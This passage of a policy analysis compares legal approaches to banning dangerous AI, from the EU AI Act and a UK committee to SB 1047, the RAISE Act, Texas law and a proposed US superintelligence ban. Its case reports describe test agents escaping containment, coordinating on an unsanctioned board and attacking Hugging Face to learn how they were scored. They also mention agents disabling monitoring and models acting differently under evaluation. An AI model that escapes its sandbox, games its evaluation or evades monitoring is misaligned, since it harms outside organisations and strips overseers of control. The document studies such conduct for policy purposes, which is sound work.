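
Article 5 restricts employers' use of AI to read workers' moods, but it doesn't limit the chance that a general-purpose model causes a disaster, even one that could kill thousands. None of the ten bans covers Larch 2, with its 4% yearly chance of a major blackout, or a model that can explain how to make a lethal pathogen. The Act separately requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but lets them decide what level is acceptable.

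The Act's history partly explains the omission. The Commission proposed the list in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, when general-purpose models were far less capable. The bans also concern what people do with a system once it is on the market or in service, whereas some of the most serious dangers could arise during development, which the Act mostly does not regulate.

In practice, an inspector can find out whether a call centre analyses its workers' voices far more easily than estimate how likely a model is to cause a blackout.

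The 2026 bans weaken that argument, because they show that legislators can describe a dangerous output, forbid systems that foreseeably produce it, and excuse a provider only if its safeguards are adequate. A similar ban could cover a model that reliably gives amateurs working instructions for a weapon capable of killing thousands. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on sexual images, which anyone can recognise, because only a specialist can tell whether instructions for a pathogen would work, and testing them could be dangerous. The standard for adequate safeguards would also matter far more, since one failure could cause a catastrophe. But legislators wouldn't need to estimate the overall probability of disaster before writing such a rule.

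The Act already provides an opportunity to consider one, because Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year. EDRi complains that legislators bypassed this procedure when they added the image bans, and calls the result rushed. The amendment took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to signature, less than a quarter of the time the original Act took. EDRi's concern about haste is reasonable, but the amendment also shows that the EU can extend the list quickly when a harm is visible and few politicians want to defend it.

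### What a British committee would ban

Britain has no equivalent list. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended creating one. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. During an inquiry lasting more than a year, the committee heard from witnesses in ten sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

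Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes the committee's proposed bans on using AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". These overlap with Article 5 and rest on the same principle, that some uses are incompatible with human rights. But the committee did not limit its ban on emotional inference to work and education, as Article 5 does. Taken literally, its ban would cover the Lisbon call centre's customers and perhaps police interviews.

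Unlike Article 5, the approach the committee described would also prohibit developing or providing very powerful AI systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which "risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including the ability to evade effective human control. This prohibition would apply before a system reached the market, whereas the EU's bans generally don't apply that early.

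The word "risk" is ambiguous. If it means any chance of serious harm, the ban might cover models already in use. If it means only a substantial chance, somebody would have to set the kind of risk threshold that a ban is supposed to make unnecessary. "Inappropriate" use of profiling is similarly unclear. The committee left the details to a public consultation, which would at least let people outside government and industry influence the limits.

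The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes that systems that pose a high risk to human rights but aren't on the banned list would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. This is stricter than the EU's approach, which lets most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves. Under the proposal, low-risk systems would face fewer requirements.

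In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first was the need to define harms and acceptable risks. The recommendations don't bind the government, which had two months to respond.

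## Other legal tests for a forbidden risk

The British committee would ban AI systems that "risk" very serious harm, but it didn't specify how much risk is too much. Legislators in California and New York tried to set a limit by forbidding only unreasonable risk. Texas and Britain have written bans that depend on a system's purpose, and a bill before the US Congress would ban systems based on what they can do, whatever their purpose or safeguards.

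### California's bill on unreasonable risk

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing such a model, or using it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

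The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- the same toll from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
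- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 avoided one of the problems with marginal risk, which is that the baseline rises with each model release. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than the models it covered. A developer could therefore have pointed to a library book containing the same information, but not to a rival's equally dangerous model.

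To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison would have helped any company that was no worse than its rivals, even if the whole industry was careless.

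An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety. In August 2024, after criticism from companies including Anthropic, Wiener softened this to reasonable care and narrowed the penalties. The attorney general could collect a penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. A court could still have ordered a developer to stop before anyone was hurt.

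Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

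Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and argued that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, but that objection concerns which models the bill covered. A legislature could apply the unreasonable-risk test to small models too. His point about high-risk settings is weaker, because someone planning to attack a power grid can get help from an ordinary chatbot. The following year, Newsom signed SB 53, which does not ban unreasonable risk.

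### New York's ban and its removal

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The harm also had to happen in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime for a person. This left a large gap. If a criminal gang followed a model's instructions and blacked out a city, SB 1047 would have covered the harm, but this test wouldn't have, however many people died, because humans carried out the attack.

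When a person misused a model, New York's bill held the developer responsible only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of that conduct that better design or security could reasonably have prevented. Courts ask similar questions in negligence cases after an accident has happened, but New York's attorney general would have had to answer them about a disaster that might never occur.

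Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it, and the legislature passed the amendments in early 2026. The amendments removed the ban on deployment. Large developers must instead publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

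Hochul presented the result as a common standard for two leading technology states, which benefits companies that operate in both. But the amendments changed what the state can forbid. Under the version the legislature first passed, New York could have tried to stop a release by showing that the risk was unreasonable. Under the amended act, a developer that publishes a lax framework, follows it and reports honestly has probably complied. Victims can still sue for negligence afterwards, though such lawsuits are difficult.

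### A forbidden purpose

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids systems developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or certain illegal sexual deepfakes. The Act bars government agencies from using AI for social scoring.

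Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking. The chatbot learns to agree with everything its users tell it and encourages a few of them to hurt themselves. The company sees this in its logs and changes nothing. A court applying an unreasonable-risk test could easily rule against the company. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that the company aimed to encourage self-harm. The company's knowledge of the problem would be useful evidence of that aim but probably not enough to prove it.

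A December 2024 draft of the Texas law would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Legislators replaced that duty with an intent requirement in the final law, under which unequal results aren't enough by themselves to prove intent to discriminate.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A violation that can't be fixed carries a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000. A developer isn't liable merely because somebody else misuses its system, and it has a defence if it found the violation through its own testing. These limits make the law easy for an honest company to obey, and mean that it rules out very little that a mainstream developer would want to do.

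Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, applies a purpose test to the software itself. Under the bill, it would be an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors wouldn't need to find an image made with the tool. Someone who downloaded a model that a stranger had adapted for this purpose could also be guilty.

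This offence would not cover a general image generator, even if some users got illegal images from it, because nobody made or adapted it to produce such images. The European Union's 2026 ban can cover such a generator if its safeguards are inadequate.

British law also made it hard for developers to check their own safeguards. Creating an illegal image was a crime even if the person was testing whether a filter worked. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child protection organisations, examine models without committing an offence.

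Britain already had a looser test for hacking tools. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply an "article", which includes software, believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Taken literally, this could apply to almost any capable coding model, since a developer with 100 million users can be fairly sure that some of them are criminals. Under their guidance, prosecutors avoid that result by considering whether the article was designed mainly for crime and whether it has widespread legitimate uses. A general-purpose model would normally pass, but only because prosecutors read the offence narrowly.

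### How weapons law can reach a developer

Existing laws against weapons of mass destruction also depend mostly on what a person knows or intends. In the United States, it is a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Another federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instruction to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the student intends to use it for one.

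A developer whose model answers millions of strangers rarely has that knowledge. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, decided in June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit that accused gun makers of aiding illegal sales. Mexico had argued that the companies knew some dealers sold to traffickers and kept supplying those dealers anyway. The justices held that such indifference to misuse didn't amount to aiding and abetting. An AI company would probably cite that ruling if it were sued over a terrorist's use of its model.

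The company's position would be much worse if its staff had read the terrorist's messages and kept the account open, because it could no longer claim ignorance. A developer wouldn't necessarily protect itself by not monitoring its users, because American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

Some weapons laws can apply to people who have no bad purpose. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government used the act to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had worked from public sources and wasn't trying to help anyone build a bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so higher courts never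 settled how far the act reaches. The same question could arise about a model that pieced together restricted information from public documents.

US export controls are stricter still in one respect, because the government can impose civil penalties on an exporter that didn't know it was breaking the rules. Companies need a licence to share certain technical knowledge with people abroad, so a model that revealed controlled information to a foreign user might put its developer in breach, although the rules generally exempt published information. Developers therefore have a legal reason to block some answers even when they don't suspect the user of wrongdoing.

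None of these laws limits the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon. Most of them would allow a developer to release a model even after concluding that it had a 10% chance of enabling an attack.

### A forbidden kind of system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would make the developer's intentions much less important. Companies now make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance, which Casar told reporters "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

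The act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two parts. One part covers a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and the other covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The first part was broader when the sponsors announced their plans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the coming bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that only equalled humans at law, accountancy and programming might have fallen under that wording but not under the later version. Under either version, the result depends heavily on whether the model is compared with an average adult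 or a leading expert.

The second part is clearer about the danger but harder to test. An evaluator can compare a model's exam results with people's, but can't let the model try to disempower humanity. The evaluator would have to infer whether it could from narrower tests of skills such as breaking into computers, evading monitoring and manipulating staff.

The bill therefore also bans systems with warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include the capacity to:

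- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Any one of them would be enough to ban a system, so nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside a company. This goes much further than developers' own capability thresholds, which usually only require more safeguards.

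The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that this means any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit its plans before development and, according to Roll Call, get final approval before public deployment.

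The two bans are hard to reconcile. The pause on advanced models is temporary, which implies that companies will eventually build them again. But if the ban on precursors has no exceptions, the department could approve only advanced models that can't deceive anyone, can't speed up AI research much and have none of the other traits. A highly capable model like that may not be possible. A model that can write good software can also help write software for training AI, and one that can write a convincing villain has at least some ability to deceive.

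*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who argued that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A British bill has the same aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

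### Would it outlaw existing models?

Reason mainly objects that the bill would ban AI that people already use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their September press release that today's models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who leads a research nonprofit, gave similar evidence to a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. Kokotajlo said that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. As Reason points out, the ban covers a system that can "automate" research, without a qualifier such as "greatly". That qualifier applies to accelerating research, and a lawyer could argue about whether the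 doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic meets it.

The sponsors could accept this and reply that existing models are too dangerous. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products "even more advanced". That argument supports stopping at today's level, but the bill's wording would make it illegal even to possess many of today's models. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. But a hospital or laboratory that relied on a model with even one banned trait would presumably have to give it up.

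Congress could exempt models that were already on the market, though criminals could still misuse them. It could instead ban a trait only above a certain level, such as the ability to do most of an AI researcher's job unaided. That would turn the list into a set of capability thresholds, and somebody would have to set each one. Without a specified level, the ban could become stricter as tests improved, as the Delaney Clause did.

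Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If a developer starts a training run believing there is a 15% chance that the model will end up with a banned trait, a jury might have to decide whether 15% was "substantial". A prison sentence could then depend on the kind of argument about probability that the ban was supposed to avoid.

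Some critics share the sponsors' fears but want a different remedy. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports creating an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but it would bind American developers before those agreements are in place.

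### A narrower ban on AI that builds better AI

In early November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on social media. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Reason reports that Casar wants a "skinny bill" on RSI alone in the next Congress and thinks it might win some Republican support.

A narrower bill that targeted only recursive self-improvement would be easier to defend than one with six targets, and it wouldn't ban models for being good at chemistry or fiction. But it would need its own definition of recursive self-improvement, because the existing bill mentions the term only once and never defines it. The choice of definition matters a great deal because developers already use AI in much of their research.

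| What the law might forbid | What it would mean for developers now |
| --- | --- |
| AI writing code used to train new models | Leading companies would have to change how nearly all their engineers work |
| AI choosing and running experiments, with staff reviewing the results | Some current research would become illegal |
| AI carrying out the whole cycle without people making the main decisions | Little would change at first |

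Kokotajlo guesses that there is about a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028. A ban on full automation alone would therefore come before most of the activity it forbids. This would help a legislature, because companies would have time to adapt and fewer existing products to defend. But the ban would be easy to get around, because a fully automated process could remain technically legal if a human approved every experiment without reading it.

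Any of these rules would be hard to enforce without access to the companies. Self-improvement happens inside a laboratory, and an inspector can't detect it by testing the products customers use. METR could study it at Anthropic only because the company agreed.

### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley had already tried to describe what makes an AI risk intolerable. Their February 2025 recommendations for companies and governments cover eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. Several of the bill's precursors belong to these categories, but the bill's list has no equivalent of discrimination or socioeconomic disruption.

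Raman and colleagues added such harms on purpose. Their first draft, in November 2024, dealt only with dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After two workshops and other feedback, they concluded that focusing on these would neglect harm that builds up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination by systems that make important decisions. They may be right about the harm, but including it makes their definition too broad for a criminal law. The definition covers "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people would disagree about almost every example of that.

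Their advice on measurement would be more useful to legislators. They recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case and distinguishing "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk. The Sanders bill bans a capacity to "uplift" weapons design, and without a base case it is hard to know what counts as uplift. Any model that explains school chemistry gives some help to someone who knows none. If the law forbade only a substantial improvement over a textbook and a search engine, a developer could design a test for it.

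Raman and colleagues also recommend a safety margin and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. They suggest thresholds for some outcomes but leave red lines to the people setting the rules.

One of the three case studies is about models that behave differently during evaluation. This is a particular problem for a law that bans the capacity to deceive. A model with a strong capacity to deceive might be the most likely to pass the test for it, and a developer could then release the model in good faith.

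Raman and colleagues also want an "affirmative safety" approach, in which the developer must show that its model is safe enough. A few months later, they argued in Tech Policy Press that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding" what is safe enough, and that independent bodies should help set the thresholds as well as run the tests. None of the bans in SB 1047, the original RAISE Act or the Texas law puts this burden of proof on the developer.

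### Larch 2 under each test

With the old safeguards, Larch 2 has a 4% chance each year of helping a criminal group cause a major blackout. Better safeguards reduce that to 1%. Suppose its developer markets it as a general assistant and also uses it to plan and run experiments for the next model.

Under SB 1047, the blackout would first have to cause enough harm to count. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected about 50 million people and cost roughly $6 billion, or $120 per person. At that rate, a blackout affecting a million people would cost $120 million, well below the bill's $500 million threshold. So suppose Larch 2's blackout would last two weeks in winter, kill 200 people and cost $2 billion.

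California's attorney general would then have to show that the risk was unreasonable. Moving from the old safeguards to the better ones would prevent an expected six deaths and $60 million in damage a year. If the better safeguards cost $30 million, the attorney general would have a strong case against releasing Larch 2 without them. With them, an expected two deaths and $20 million in damage a year would remain. If the only further precaution would halve this but cost $500 million, a court probably wouldn't require it. The court might still decide that a 1% chance of killing 200 people was too much for a general assistant.

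The developer could do these sums before release and still not know the answer, because its 4% estimate might be wrong by a factor of three and no court has decided a frontier-model case under this test. It could be fairly confident that skipping a cheap and effective safeguard was illegal, but much less confident about the final 1%.

In Texas, Larch 2 would be legal with either set of safeguards, or with none, because its developer doesn't aim to encourage crime. The developer would know this in advance, since it knows its own purpose. The attorney general would need evidence of a different purpose, perhaps from internal messages, training data or advertising. A crude program built to urge people to attack power stations would break the law even if it had almost no chance of persuading anyone. The Texas test can therefore forbid a less dangerous system while permitting a more dangerous one.

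The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid Larch 2 if it can greatly accelerate AI research or get around restrictions to hack into computers. It can probably do both. Better safeguards wouldn't make the model legal, because they make customers less likely to misuse an ability but don't remove it from the model. Prosecutors would have to prove that the model had such a trait and, for the criminal penalties, that the developer was at least reckless. The developer could test for some traits, but only after training had begun, when the developer might already be developing and possessing a banned system.

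| | SB 1047 | Texas law | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must be proved | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | A forbidden aim | Superintelligence or one listed precursor |
| Who must prove it | California's attorney general | Texas's attorney general | Federal authorities |
| Earliest stage covered by the ban | Use beyond training and evaluation | Development | Development, possession or funding |
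| Could the developer know in advance? | In clear cases | Almost always | Often, but perhaps only after training starts |
| Larch 2 with old safeguards | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Larch 2 with better safeguards | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |

The original RAISE Act would have led to a different result from SB 1047 on the same facts. New York's definition of critical harm wouldn't cover the attack, because a criminal group carries it out. If Larch 2 could complete the whole intrusion with no meaningful human intervention, the act would apply, and New York could make much the same argument about safeguards as California.

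A developer that wanted certainty before releasing Larch 2 would need a regulator with the power to approve it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act gave no regulator that power, so the developer would have had to judge for itself and defend that judgement later. The federal bill would require the new department's approval once the pause ended. But the department could not approve Larch 2, however good the safeguards were, unless Congress also let it make exceptions for precursors.

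## Case reports: incidents, enforcement and inquiries

Larch 2 is hypothetical, but in July 2026 real AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. California responded with laws much older than AI. The European Commission may use the AI Act, though lawyers disagree about whether it applies to tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the agents on experimental models in a test environment meant to be isolated. The agents escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200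 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

Anthropic had a similar failure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that one of the company's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

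The break-in fell far below OpenAI's published definition of severe harm, so it didn't test the company's written limit. But OpenAI's monitoring failed. California alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

The state also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments and training. This can be justified, because a developer has to test a model without safeguards to learn how dangerous it would be without them. Suppose Larch's developer switches off the model's refusals to measure its inherent risk. During the test, the safeguards that protect the public from Larch's customers have no effect. Safety then depends almost entirely on containment, so the test could be one of the riskiest things the developer ever does with the model.

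California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counts as losing control. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would be 8%, while 80 in a million would be 1 in 12,500. There is also no matching count of the times a developer's limit stopped a dangerous experiment, because nobody reports an experiment that didn't happen. The break-in shows that containment can fail, but we can't infer from it how often such limits prevent harm.

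SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these failures. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes and breaks into a company without hurting anyone might not meet either description.

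### California's lawsuit

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the break-in. On November 16, Bonta sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

In California, unfair competition includes misleading the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but didn't deliver them. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts have some discretion over what counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of 100,000 misled Californians as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky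 practices.

A company that had promised less would be harder to sue for misleading people. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but it does require a substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights, such as a factory poisoning a river. California courts weigh the seriousness of the interference against the usefulness of the activity, so a judge may have to decide how much risk a developer can impose on strangers while testing a model. SB 1047 would have put a similar question to the courts, but its ban wouldn't have applied to evaluations.

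The state has won large nuisance cases before. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. That lead was already on people's walls, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes lies in future experiments, which makes it harder to measure and clean up.

The California Attorney General's Office announced the case in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), making the externality argument that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

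OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework to spot agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

Anthropic's breach supports the claim that the problem is common, but pointing out that a problem is common is a weak defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The reasoning applies here too, although that wasn't a nuisance case.

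Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. Some of the evidence comes from the company's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such admissions in court is fair, but it gives every developer a reason to publish less.

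The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. The state still has to prove the allegations in its complaint.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

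Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

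Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December or perhaps January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

The maximum fine would be 3% of annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. That is less than half the maximum fine for a breach of Article 5.

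Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to leave. On the other hand, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt.

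The exemption may depend largely on whether the experimental models count as new. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. If the agents ran on a variant of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model had reached the market. If they ran on a new model, the case for the exemption looks much stronger.

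The companies could also point out that the break-in at Hugging Face happened before the Commission had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Act's duties for those models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained that power only on 2 August 2026.

If the companies won, a developer might have to control a model's risks once customers could use it, but not while testing the same model with its safeguards off.

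### Grok's sexualised images

The scandal over Grok began with an ordinary product feature. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, began replying to photographs of people and asking Grok to undress them. The chatbot posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't establish how many of the people were real or had consented, so the number of victims is less certain.

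xAI's published limit concerned only large-scale attacks, so it had no bearing on these images. The company had also been advertising a "spicy" mode for its image and video tool since August 2025. None of the eight bans then in Article 5 specifically covered such images, and authorities turned to other laws.

| Authority | What it did in early 2026 | Main legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok, on 10 and 11 January | Rules on online content |
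| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and demanded two days later that it stop | State laws on sexual images and unfair competition |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms |
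| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry into X in February | EU data protection law |

On 9 January, X limited image requests in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister called this insulting to victims. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still got sexualised images in most of their attempts.

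X tightened its rules twice within a week, while several governments were acting or threatening to act. It is therefore impossible to tell which governments influenced the company, or whether bad publicity alone would have been enough.

The episode also cannot show whether an earlier ban would have worked better. Other large developers offered image tools under the same laws without a scandal on this scale, which suggests that xAI was willing to accept more risk. A possible fine of 7% of turnover might have made it more cautious, but it might also have led to years of argument over whether xAI's safeguards were adequate.

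Some regulators lacked the power to investigate everything that had gone wrong. Ofcom could investigate X but not the making of images in Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot that people use alone. The Commission was investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which heard evidence about sexualised deepfakes, called British law on AI "patchy and confused". It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. xAI owned both the model and the social network, so it could not shift the blame to another business. But someone harmed by a small company's app might be unable to hold the developer of the underlying model liable.

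### Enforcement of Article 5

When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed Article 5 in early 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under it. This is partly because national authorities enforce the bans, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. The two bans on sexual images took effect only on 2 December 2026, so there has been almost no time for a case under them.

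Authorities may also prefer laws they already know how to use. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Article 5 now bans this practice, but the authority used data protection law, as French, Italian and Greek authorities had done in earlier Clearview cases. Clearview replied that the decision was unenforceable because the company had no place of business or customers in the EU. A larger fine under Article 5 could be hard to enforce for the same reason.

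A lack of fines doesn't mean that the bans have failed. If the Lisbon call centre decides not to buy software that monitors its workers' voices, no authority will record that decision, and a call centre that uses the software secretly may not appear in any record either. To find out how often the bans prevent harm, researchers would need to know how common the practices were before February 2025 and how common they are now.

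### Britain's missing definition of acceptable risk

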